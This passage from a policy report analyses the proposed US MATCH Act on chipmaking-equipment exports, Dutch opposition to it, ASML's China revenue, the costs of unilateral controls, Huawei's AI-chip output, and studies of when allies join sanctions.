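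The act would accept other measures with "the same practical effect". For example, the Dutch government could try to list every kind of equipment that an advanced plant might need, then refuse licences only for the listed plants. But the act covers almost any item with American content or an American-made chip, so the list would have to be extremely long, and even a government that agreed with the aim might miss the deadline.

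In November the Dutch government formally rejected the proposal, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the act's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten and Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the act. Sjoerdsma arranged to leave a trade mission in the United Arab Emirates for talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December.

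Sjoerdsma holds that the Netherlands must decide for itself what Dutch companies may sell to China. The Dutch government already restricts many of the same machines, so the dispute is partly about who decides. A public American deadline for controls aimed at China would also make it much harder for the Dutch government to present its controls as neutral between countries.

The European Commission also objects to the method. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them unilaterally, IO+ reports.

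If the act passed, the EU would have legal ways to resist. Its blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, and the Commission could propose adding this one. An anti-coercion law in force since 2023 also allows the EU to respond to economic pressure with tariffs and other trade restrictions. A blocking order would leave ASML caught between two governments, as European companies were in the 1982 pipeline dispute. The United States has more leverage now than it did then, because it could cut off components that ASML needs to supply any of its customers. Using that leverage fully would also hurt TSMC, Intel and the American chip designers that depend on ASML's machines.

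### How much business does ASML have to lose?

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. Some other reports say China provides about a fifth of the company's revenue, while others say more than a third. These figures differ mainly because they cover different years and some leave out servicing income.

| Year | China's share | What it measures |
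|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 36% | All sales, from the House Select Committee |
| 2025 | About 20% | ASML's forecast from December 2024 |
| 2025 | 33% | Machine sales, from ASML's annual results |
| 2026 | About 20% | ASML's forecast from January 2026 |

The 2025 forecast was far too low, so the 2026 forecast also deserves some caution, although IO+ still reported a share of about one-fifth in December 2026. The $9 billion estimate fits either year. TechInsights put ASML's 2025 revenue at $27.5 billion, which is close to the company's machine sales alone, and 33% of that is $9.1 billion. In January 2026, ASML forecast total revenue of €34–39 billion for the year, and a fifth of that is roughly €7–8 billion, or $8–9 billion at recent exchange rates.

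ASML would lose the whole $9 billion only in an extreme case. It also sells China older lithography machines that do not use immersion, and both House texts spare existing foreign-owned factories. Demand for AI chips is strong enough that ASML could probably sell some of the blocked machines elsewhere. But an annual sales figure does not include the future orders ASML would lose if Chinese customers switched permanently to a domestic supplier.

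The MATCH Act could also hurt Japanese companies, and IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Tokyo Electron may have the most to lose, since it relied on China more than ASML did in 2024 and makes tools that an advanced plant needs in large numbers.

### Should ASML keep servicing machines in China?

A ban on new machines would leave in place those already in Chinese factories. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous blogger who specialises in the subject, cites an estimate of 350 advanced lithography machines operating there. The blogger criticises politicians and the press for ignoring what would happen to those machines if ASML had to stop providing parts and maintenance.

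Immersion machines need regular maintenance. The laser chambers that produce their light wear out, the optics degrade under ultraviolet radiation, and engineers have to recalibrate the moving parts so that each layer lines up with the one below. Both House texts define servicing broadly enough to cover this work, whether done in person or remotely. The definition also includes software updates, training, troubleshooting and advice on adjusting the production process.

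The original bill would have required officials to refuse licences for such work. The substitute requires a licence without directly setting a policy of denial. However, officials would also have to certify to Congress each year that they judged servicing applications by the same standard as exports, which face a presumption of denial. The substitute is therefore less open to routine maintenance than the licence requirement alone suggests. @lithos_graphein wrote in November that the Senate version would cut off servicing. McGuire's description of the December text is about exports of tools, so it does not settle whether that text would do the same.

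If ASML withdrew, its machines in Chinese fabs would probably become less accurate gradually and spend more time out of use. The fabs could keep machines running by using stored parts, taking components from other machines, or hiring engineers with experience of ASML's equipment. Production of advanced chips would probably suffer first, because it relies on multi-patterning.

Chinese fabs kept making advanced chips after American toolmakers stopped servicing their equipment in 2022. @lithos_graphein attributes this partly to Western lithography machines and partly to ways of running a fab that most Western companies would not accept. But allied companies mostly kept working there, so the American withdrawal is weak evidence of what would happen without ASML.

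Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, argues that American and allied servicing also speeds up China's development of its own immersion machines, which are not yet ready for production. Working fabs give Chinese toolmakers somewhere to test new equipment alongside proven machines. Chiu adds that Washington may be able to restrict this servicing under existing American rules, without the MATCH Act, and points to two of them. One can forbid servicing an item when the person doing the work knows it was involved in an export violation.

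A servicing ban that covered every immersion machine in Chinese-owned fabs would also affect plants making older chips, since immersion lithography is useful for chips well behind the most advanced nodes. Foreign manufacturers buy these older chips for cars and appliances, and a shortage could close factories outside China, as the Nexperia dispute did. Limiting the ban to advanced plants would reduce this risk, but some plants can switch between older and more advanced chips.

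The supplier can also withdraw servicing only once. The Dutch government can threaten to stop ASML from maintaining the machines only while ASML is still doing so, which is an argument for waiting if the aim is to deter some future Chinese action. If the aim is to slow China down, there is an argument for acting soon, because a cutoff would do the most damage before Chinese engineers learned to maintain the machines themselves.

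### Would a ban speed up Chinese substitutes?

Opponents of wider controls argue that a complete ban would push Chinese fabs towards domestic machines. Fabs normally avoid unproven equipment because a fault can ruin many wafers. If they could no longer buy from ASML, they would have to accept that risk, and Chinese toolmakers would get orders and practical experience. Those toolmakers have already increased their share of equipment in Chinese fabs under the existing controls.

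The sponsors reply that China is trying to replace foreign machines anyway. According to @lithos_graphein, the prevailing view in Washington is that time is running out, because the controls will be useless once Chinese lithography machines work. On that view, leaving sales open helps Chinese fabs while they have no good alternative. Chiu's assessment that the Chinese machines are not ready supports the claim that a ban would still hurt those fabs, but it does not show how much sooner the machines would be ready under a ban.

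Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on the product. Chinese companies can already make many etching and deposition tools, so a ban on those might mainly help Chinese suppliers. Immersion lithography tools are much harder to replace, so a ban on them could cause a longer delay. The chokepoint test reflects this difference. The original bill would have required officials to judge Chinese capability as of the date the act became law. The substitute does not fix the date, so the annual review could account for Chinese progress, although some equipment would be on the list regardless.

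The Chinese government opposes the act regardless of how it would affect Chinese toolmakers. Chow reports that in July it denounced the three chip measures then entering the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains. It could retaliate against allies as well as the United States. The suspension of its wider rare earth controls ends on 10 January 2027, which could be only weeks after the act became law.

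### Pax Silica

The Dutch government opposes the act but still cooperates with Washington on supply chains. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea and several other partners. The coalition covers the materials and industries that AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres.

Members endorse a political declaration, not a treaty, in which they agree to work together to reduce risky dependencies, look for joint investments and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. It does not oblige them to copy the American control list, apply a presumption of denial or stop servicing machines in China. The Dutch government could therefore join and still decide for itself which licences to give ASML.

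## What unilateral controls have cost and what they have achieved

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that the existing American controls cost American companies business and work less well while allies keep selling to China. Studies of the cost have found anything from $130 billion in lost market value to no visible harm to research. The gain is harder to measure because nobody knows how far Chinese companies would have got without the controls.

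### American suppliers with restricted customers

The best evidence on past costs comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues. They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List and two similar lists, then used a database of business relationships to find the American companies that supplied those organisations.

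To measure how investors reacted, they estimated how each supplier's share price would normally have moved with the rest of the market. They compared that estimate with the actual movement from 10 days before a customer's listing to 20 days after it. Across 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022, shares fell 2.5% more than expected, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and about $130 billion in total.

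After a listing, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to similar-sized companies in the same industries that exported to China but had no listed customers. Operating profit fell by about a quarter of its average level, but investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly.

The suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries over the next three years. They also gave up Chinese business that the rules still allowed, ending more relationships with unlisted Chinese companies and forming 60–68% fewer new ones. They may have done so because they feared further controls or thought the buyers might resell to listed companies.

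The $130 billion figure is less reliable than the percentages. It reflects investors' first guess about all the profits the suppliers would lose in future, so it can't be compared with a year's lost sales. It is also based on applying the average percentage fall to an average company worth roughly $34 billion, so it is too high if the largest companies' shares fell by less than 2.5%.

The company accounts end in 2022, so they cover almost none of the effect of that October's chip rules. The suppliers came from several industries, mostly electronics and industrial machinery. CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, a memo on the domestic cost of the chip controls, draws on the same study for its conclusion that American companies are not finding new buyers, so it adds little independent evidence on that point.

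### Projections for the whole chip industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, paid for an earlier and much gloomier forecast by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Varas and Varadarajan (2020), in *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, considered two scenarios for the following three to five years. BCG modelled supply and demand for more than 30 types of chip and projected these losses for American companies:

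| Scenario | Loss of revenue | Loss of world market share |
|---|---|---|
| The United States keeps its existing Entity List restrictions | 16% | 8 percentage points |
| The United States bans all chip sales to Chinese customers | 37% | 18 percentage points |

BCG expected the fall in revenue to force severe cuts in research and eliminate 15,000–40,000 skilled jobs. It thought South Korea would probably overtake the United States within a few years if restrictions tightened.

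BCG's forecast that American companies would lose market share looks wrong so far. The United States tightened its restrictions after 2020, yet American companies had 50.4% of world chip sales in 2024, slightly above the 45–50% that BCG gave as their usual share. BCG could not have foreseen the boom in AI chips, which may have masked losses elsewhere. But such a forecast is of little use to policymakers if one new product can reverse it.

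The 2024 figure appears in ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that wants chip controls kept to a minimum. ITIF estimated what would happen if American chip companies lost the entire Chinese market. They would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, and ITIF calculated the effect on research from that:

lost research spending = lost sales × share of sales spent on research = $76.7 billion × 17.7% ≈ $13.6 billion

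This is 24% of the $56.2 billion the industry spent on research in 2024. ITIF used a similar fixed ratio to estimate that the industry would support more than 80,000 fewer jobs.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. ITIF assumed that American companies would find no other buyers and that foreign competitors would take all their Chinese sales. It also assumed that the United States would not use the foreign direct product rule, which it already uses for AI chips. The model uses the same American share of the Chinese market for every kind of chip, including memory, in which South Korean companies are much stronger.

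ITIF says that full separation is hypothetical. In its mildest scenario, the United States restricts only listed Chinese companies, and the loss is $7.7 billion a year. But ITIF based that figure on an assumption that American companies would lose a tenth of their Chinese sales.

### Did companies cut research?

For CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher used companies' calls with investors to decide which of the 30 firms in a leading American index of chip shares the controls had affected. He then compared research spending in the two years before and after each set of rules.

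After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, affected and unaffected companies both raised their research spending by about 30%. Patent applications rose by 21% at the affected companies and 12% at the others. After the October 2022 controls, affected companies raised research spending by 68% and the others by 27%. It was too early to compare patents after the 2022 controls. Schumacher found no case of a manager telling investors that the 2019 restrictions had reduced innovation.

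These results do not mean that the controls helped. The October 2022 rules covered the most advanced chips and the tools that make them, so the affected companies were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom. Schumacher gives this as one explanation for the results, along with government subsidies, close links with advanced customers, and the companies' large market shares and profits. His sample also has a selection problem. He used the index as it stood in September 2024, which would leave out any company that the controls had damaged badly enough to drop out.

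The studies disagree partly because they measure different things and compare them with different alternatives.

| Study | Companies | Compared with | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosignani and colleagues | 156 American suppliers in several industries | Similar companies without listed customers | Authors work at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts |
| BCG | The American chip industry | A forecast without the restrictions | Semiconductor Industry Association |
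| ITIF | The American chip industry | A forecast with full access to China | No named sponsor |
| CSIS | 30 American and allied chip companies | Chip companies that reported no effect | No named sponsor |

A listing could reduce an ordinary supplier's revenue by 8.6% while a maker of AI chips increased its research budget. Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers cut jobs but not investment, which fits Schumacher's results better than BCG's prediction of severe research cuts. The past losses look real but too small to have damaged American research, at least while demand for AI chips is booming. None of the studies can show what would happen if that demand fell.

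### Losses at Nvidia and the American toolmakers

Demand elsewhere can quickly make up for lost sales in China. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the quarter after the US government began to require licences for the chip in April 2025. Nvidia sold no H20s in China that quarter, but it sold about $650 million worth to unrestricted customers elsewhere, which let it release $180 million it had set aside against unsold stock. Its revenue from data-centre processors fell by only 1% from the previous quarter, to $33.8 billion, and was 50% higher than a year earlier.

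In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and profit of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That profit was larger than the American chip industry's research spending in all of 2024, so ITIF's fixed ratio between sales and research clearly does not fit Nvidia.

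In November, Nvidia stopped H200 sales to China that had brought in $2.4 billion in a quarter, roughly 2% of its revenue. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, notes that Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no data-centre processor sales in China.

Nvidia might have grown even faster with free access to China, so its fast growth does not prove that the controls cost it little. The cost depends partly on manufacturing capacity. If Nvidia can sell every chip its suppliers make, a chip it cannot sell in China goes to another customer, but if capacity catches up with demand, each lost Chinese order will reduce its revenue. The Chinese government has also discouraged purchases, so Nvidia would not recover all of its lost Chinese sales if the United States lifted its controls.

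American toolmakers depend far more on China. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together sold about $1.0 billion less to restricted Chinese companies in 2024 than in 2022, but China still provided 36–42% of each company's revenue because Chinese fabs bought so much equipment for making older chips.

The toolmakers' larger risk is that Chinese customers switch to domestic machines and never return. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds that the controls have limited China's access to equipment for the newest chips, but also that China is reducing American companies' market share and therefore the revenue they use for research.

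### How hard is it to remove American parts?

The clearest case of design-out is the removal of American parts by European satellite makers after 1999. Alcatel started marketing a satellite free of American munitions controls about three years after the rule change. There are few well-documented cases in chipmaking equipment, largely because of how the rules work.

Dutch and Japanese toolmakers have had little reason to redesign their machines without American parts, because the December 2024 rule exempted exports from their countries. Companies without an exemption gain little by removing those parts, because the rule also covers machines containing chips made with American tools. The lack of examples of such redesigns is therefore weak evidence about what allied companies would do if the MATCH Act ended the exemptions.

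The controls give Chinese companies a stronger reason to avoid American technology, since they can lose their supplies at any time. CSIS's *Sourcing Requirements and U.S. Technological Competitiveness* warns that conditions on American chip subsidies could encourage Beijing's efforts to design out American products. Schumacher points out that it is hard to tell whether American companies lose Chinese customers because of the controls or because China was already building its own supply chain.

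Huawei's AI chips give some idea of how long a redesign takes, although the parts Huawei replaced were South Korean. Its leading chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, used high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. By early 2026 Huawei was mass-producing the Ascend 950PR. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, thinks this chip uses a simpler kind of memory from the Chinese company CXMT. The new chip holds as much data as the old one but moves it half as fast.

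Huawei may have started the design before the restriction, so the roughly 15 months between the two dates are not a reliable measure of how long the work took. Huawei also limited the damage by aiming the chip at the first stage of answering a user's request, when a model reads the text, because that stage needs less memory speed. Huawei was able to replace one component fairly quickly, but the change made the chip less useful for other work.

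### EUV machines compared with etching and deposition tools

If controls work better when all suppliers take part, China should have made the least progress with the tools that no supplier will sell it. The table compares the report's earlier figures and adds Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese lithography.

| Tool | Access for Chinese fabs | Position of Chinese toolmakers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | None, because the Dutch government does not license sales by ASML, the only supplier | No production machine, and probably none until after 2030 |
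| Immersion DUV lithography | Licences required for advanced models, but China bought 70% of ASML's immersion machines in 2024 | Machines not ready for production |
| Dry etching | American restrictions broader than Japanese ones | 11% of world sales in 2024 |
| Deposition | American restrictions broader than Dutch and Japanese ones | 7% of world sales in 2024, but less than 1% for tools that deposit one atomic layer at a time |

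At first sight, the sales record supports joint controls. No other company has supplied China with the EUV machines that ASML cannot sell there, while Tokyo Electron and Chinese toolmakers have gained business in etching and deposition.

Crosignani and colleagues found a similar pattern across industries. Chinese companies on the American lists replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and kept roughly the same number of suppliers. Revenue also rose at the listed companies' suppliers outside the United States, especially those in allied countries. They used ASML as their example, but Tokyo Electron would have been a better one because ASML has no American competitor in lithography.

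But EUV machines are also harder to build than etching machines, so Chinese engineers would probably have mastered etching first under any set of controls.

The technical difficulty of a chipmaking tool seems to explain China's progress in building it better than the number of countries that restrict it. China has been able to buy immersion lithography machines in large numbers, yet its own versions are not ready. Atomic-layer deposition tools also remain a Chinese weakness, although American restrictions on deposition are broader than allied ones.

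Chinese government policy is another explanation. BCG expected in 2020 that China's existing industrial plan could raise the share of its chip demand met by Chinese companies from 14% to 25–40% by 2025. The forecast covered chips, not tools, but it shows that China was trying to replace foreign suppliers before the 2022 controls. Those controls gave Chinese fabs another reason to try domestic tools. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports a study that found more high-quality innovation at Chinese technology companies under American dual-use controls between 2007 and 2019. That period precedes the main chip rules, so the study is only indirect evidence about them.

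The stronger evidence for joint control is that Chinese fabs have been able to buy hundreds of advanced Western lithography machines but no EUV machines, which limits the chips they can make. Epoch AI calculates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest processors fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead until 2030, because SMIC can make only small improvements without EUV.

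American companies do not make EUV machines, so withholding American lithography equipment would not have stopped SMIC from narrowing that gap if the Netherlands had kept selling them. American restrictions on other tools might still have slowed SMIC. American controls on etching and deposition tools can raise costs and cause delays, but a fab can often turn to a Japanese or Chinese supplier.

### How much AI computing power does China have?

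Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its output is the best available measure of how far China has replaced foreign chips with its own. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year. The estimate measures each company's output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same total performance.

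| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's output is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, and would reach only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates. These figures compare performance on paper, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap larger. The gap is smaller relative to price, since Epoch AI assumes that the latest Huawei chip will cost about half as much as Nvidia's B300. For work limited by memory speed, the two chips might offer similar value for money.

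Huawei's production is still growing. It made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, four times the upper limit that American officials had predicted. The 2026 total is also well above the earlier forecast that a memory shortage could cut output of Huawei's most powerful processor to about 300,000. That forecast was close for chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, of which Epoch AI expects 240,000. It missed the ways around the shortage:

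- About 750,000 chips will use the slower memory.
- About 430,000 will use stockpiled foreign memory, or memory smuggled in 2025.
- About 80,000 will use other smuggled memory.

The stockpiles will probably run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Much of this shortage comes from the United States using the foreign direct product rule to restrict sales by SK Hynix and Samsung. They are the dominant suppliers, so there was no large competitor to replace them. The shortage is the clearest sign that extraterritorial control can work without matching allied rules, although smuggling and the stockpiles have limited its effect.

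The research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about Chinese manufacturing. It estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Huawei. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, because a finished AI chip also needs memory, but it suggests that Huawei's output could rise quickly if Chinese companies solved the memory problem.

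In August 2025, Geopolitechs reported an executive's claim that Chinese companies led by Huawei had largely overcome the American restrictions. That claim looks premature on these figures, but some American claims look exaggerated too. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Huawei could increase production a hundredfold by 2027 and still not reach half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, a 25-fold increase would match Nvidia's entire 2026 output.

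Individual data centres show the same gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building, then worked out how much electricity the computers inside could use. They estimated which chips each building contained from Huawei's chip sales at the time the building opened.

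They concluded that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is uncertain (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000) because nobody outside Huawei can see which chips are in the buildings. Even the top of the range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

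One site does not show China's total computing power, because Chinese companies also own Nvidia chips and rent others abroad. The comparison also does not show how much of the gap the controls caused, since American companies were ahead before 2022 and have spent heavily since. But Huawei's earlier use of TSMC dies and South Korean memory suggests that it would be making more and better chips if it could still buy both freely.

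Chinese AI developers are nevertheless ordering Huawei's chips in large numbers. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a data centre that DeepSeek is building for the Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory. Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so 160,000 of them would give DeepSeek roughly as much computing power as Horinger has now. They would also take up half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

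## When allies agree to match controls

How well an American control on chipmaking equipment works often depends on what the Dutch and Japanese governments decide. Allied governments have matched some American controls and refused to match others, and what they stood to gain or lose explains much of the difference.

### An ally's costs and benefits

An allied government has reason to match an American control if:

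security value + American inducements + expected American penalty > profit given up + expected Chinese retaliation

The security value is what the ally's government thinks the control adds to its country's safety. Inducements include exemptions from American rules and easier access to American technology. The expected penalty is the harm that American action would do to an ally that refuses, multiplied by the chance that Washington will act. Expected retaliation is calculated the same way. The profit given up includes profit on sales that the ally's companies already make and on any they could take from American companies.

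The invented numbers below describe one ally in three situations. In the first, Washington asks for a joint control but lets its own companies keep selling. In the second, it stops their sales without waiting for the ally. In the third, some years later, the ally's toolmakers have replaced most of their American parts.

| Invented figures, $ million a year | American companies still selling | American companies withdrawn | American parts replaced |
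|---|---|---|---|
| Security value | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| American inducements | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected American penalty | 20% × 500 = 100 | 60% × 500 = 300 | 60% × 200 = 120 |
| **Total for matching** | **450** | **750** | **570** |
| Profit given up | 300 | 500 | 500 |
| Expected Chinese retaliation | 25% × 800 = 200 | 25% × 800 = 200 | 25% × 800 = 200 |
| **Total against matching** | **500** | **700** | **700** |
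| Decision | Refuse | Match | Refuse |

The American withdrawal gives the ally new reasons both to refuse and to match. Its companies could now take over the sales American companies gave up, so matching would cost them $500 million in profit instead of $300 million. But the ally also concludes that Washington is serious and raises its estimate of the chance of a penalty from 20% to 60%. The security value rises too, because an allied ban achieves more once American companies have stopped selling. In this example the ally decides to match. If it had put the chance of a penalty at only 40%, the total in favour would have been $650 million and it would have refused, and American companies would have lost their sales to allied competitors.

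Once design-out leaves the ally's toolmakers needing fewer American parts, a penalty costs them $200 million instead of $500 million, and the ally has reason to drop the control. Design-out could take a long time in practice, because the foreign direct product rule also covers machines containing chips made with American tools. An agreement based on a shared view of the threat is less vulnerable. An ally that valued the control at $500 million for its own security would keep it even after its toolmakers replaced the American parts.

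How much foreign companies profit from backfilling American sales depends on the product. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* quotes Peter Wennink, who ran ASML when the October 2022 rules came out. He thought his Chinese customers could find substitutes for some American deposition and measuring tools in Japan, the Netherlands and elsewhere. China had found other suppliers before. When it started Project 909 in the 1990s to develop its own chips, Japanese, Dutch and German companies sold it sensitive equipment before American officials had finished discussing whether to license American companies' sales. But ASML has no American competitor in lithography, so it has no American sales to take over there, and it could lose its own large business in China.

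The inequality leaves out some influences. A government may want to match a control but lack the legal power to do so. A public threat can also make agreement harder, since few ministers want voters to think a foreign government sets their export policy. Each ally's decision also depends on what the others do, which helps explain why Japan waited for the Netherlands in 2023.

### Research on sanctions

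An American promise or threat affects an ally's decision only if the ally believes it. *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (Martin 1993) studied 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945. One country usually took the lead, and the others were tempted to let it bear the cost, so the leader used threats or side payments to get their help. Martin argued that other governments are more likely to believe a leader that has adopted costly sanctions itself or acted through an international institution, because backing down would then damage its reputation more. In the data, costly sanctions were associated with more cooperation.

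This is only a correlation, and leaders may be more willing to adopt expensive sanctions when they already expect support. The sample also leaves out cases where nobody took the lead and no sanctions followed. But Martin measured whether other countries cooperated, the same question Washington faces with its allies, so the finding applies to technology controls better than most sanctions research does. The finding also fits Estevez's description of the October 2022 rules as a "down payment" and helps explain why the pipeline sanctions failed in 1982. American companies lobbied heavily to soften those sanctions, and members of Congress introduced bills to end them. Martin infers that Congress would not have supported escalating the dispute to a trade war.

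Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, asked whether cooperation helps sanctions succeed once countries have agreed on it. He measured how much target countries conceded in 110 cases from 1914 to 1990. More cooperation went with larger concessions when an international organisation backed the sanctions, but with smaller concessions when none did, so coalitions without that backing did worse than one country acting alone.

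Drezner attributes the difference to backsliding, in which governments join a coalition and later leave it. His example is the American grain embargo that followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to exploit it. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina withdrew. Australia and then Canada increased their sales, and in 1980 the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain. A target that expects backsliding has good reason to wait. Drezner thinks international organisations help by compensating wavering members, reassuring each member that the others will stay, and giving governments an argument against domestic critics.

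The evidence that backing from international organisations helps sanctions succeed is thinner than the summary suggests. Organisations backed only 24 of the sanctions, and only 10 of the 110 cases involved extensive cooperation. Drezner's estimates also imply that coalitions backed by an organisation did better than a single country only when cooperation was fairly extensive.

The larger difficulty is that technology controls have a different aim. Peez (2026), in *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide*, distinguishes sanctions that coerce a country into changing its policy from those that constrain what it can do or signal disapproval. The chip controls are mainly meant to constrain, so they can succeed even if the Chinese government never makes a concession. A study that measures success by concessions would still count them as a failure.

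Drezner's figures on economic damage are more relevant to constraint. Sanctions cost the target about 1.0% of its national income when the leading country acted alone and 3.6% when cooperation was extensive. An organisation's backing made no statistically significant difference to the damage. Coalitions without that backing therefore did more damage than a country acting alone, even though they won smaller concessions. This result favours joint technology controls more than Drezner's main finding does. However, national income is a poor measure of how far a control delays a country's chip industry. Backsliding would also matter more for chipmaking equipment than for grain, because one supplier could end the shortage.

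Later studies support Drezner's finding about institutions but not his finding about coalitions. With newer data, Bapat and Morgan (2009) found that multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones, depending on how many issues were in dispute and whether an institution was involved. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested how much such findings depend on researchers' choices. It covered 842 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions from 1971 to 2000 and ran a regression for each of the 262,143 possible combinations of 18 factors. Severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution were consistently associated with success, which again meant that the target gave way or negotiated a settlement. The participation of more than one country made no consistent difference. Institutions may appear more effective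 partly because they choose easier cases.

*How Many Hands to Make Sanctions Work?* (Weber and Schneider, 2020) compared American and European Union sanctions between 1989 and 2015. American threats succeeded more often than European ones, but European sanctions did better once imposed. Weber and Schneider attribute this to selection, because targets that are likely to give in do so when the United States threatens them, leaving it to impose sanctions mostly on the stubborn ones. They also found that the EU imposed sanctions less often, and made them milder, when its members' economic ties with the target differed more. That finding probably carries over to chip controls, since it concerns the difficulty of reaching agreement. For example, the Netherlands has far more chipmaking equipment sales to lose in China than Latvia does.

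### The seven cases compared

The table lists supercomputers and satellites separately because Japan cooperated on supercomputers, while European governments did not match the satellite controls. The entries on shared threat are judgements.

| Case | Main suppliers | Shared threat | Allies' trade with the target | Breadth of the control | Allies' legal powers | American inducement or threat | Outcome |
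|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–94 | Up to 17 members, plus neutral countries | Strong | Small | Broad, with exceptions | Enough to license listed goods, but enforcement was weak | Aid and the threat to end it; penalties over the pipeline | Lasting agreement with leaks; allies defied the pipeline ban |
| Supercomputers, from 1984 | 2 | Moderate, over nuclear weapons | Unclear | Narrow | Sufficient | Proposal in 1995 to end the arrangement unless Japan loosened it | Agreement, until the technology spread |
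| Satellites, from 1999 | Several | Weak | Attractive Chinese launches and customers | All commercial communications satellites | Not tested | Control over American parts | No matching; design-out |
| Chipmaking equipment, 2022–23 | 3 | Moderate | Large | Narrow lists of machines | Sufficient for lists | Exemption for allies that matched | Partial matching within 11 months |
| Equipment exemptions, 2024 | 3, plus parts makers | Moderate | Large | Wider lists and named buyers | Weak for named buyers | Exemption that did not require matching | Longer allied lists; few limits on named buyers |
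| AI chips, 2025–26 | The United States, with Taiwanese and South Korean factories | Varied | Varied | Worldwide at first | Varied | Access to chips | Washington dropped the framework and made separate deals |
| Nexperia and South Korean factories, 2025 | Several | Moderate | Large | Subsidiaries of listed companies; equipment for foreign-owned plants | Varied | Loss of supplies, with possible exemptions | Suspension and annual permits; no matching rule |
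| MATCH Act, 2026 | 3, plus parts makers | Moderate | Large | Countrywide and plant-wide | Weak for plant-wide controls | Deadline, then American law | Dutch opposition; not yet law |

The two agreements outside CoCom involved two or three suppliers and short lists of products. With few suppliers, each government can more easily see whether the others are keeping their promises. A short list limits lost sales and leaves less to argue about. The CSIS trade specialist William Reinsch has testified that countries struggle to agree on what to control beyond a few obvious items, such as fissile material and stealth technology.

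CoCom does not fit this pattern, since it had many members and long lists, but the Soviet military threat and the small amount of trade at stake probably made up for that. The Netherlands and Japan joined the 2023 agreement even though China was an important market for both. Their total trade with China seems to have mattered less than what they expected to lose from the specific control. Both governments predicted little effect on their companies, and they have been much slower to restrict everything a named Chinese chipmaker can buy.

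Legal powers affect what allies can offer, but a government might not use the powers it has. Existing law helped the Dutch and Japanese governments act in 2023, whereas Germany was reluctant to use its power over Zeiss's shipments.

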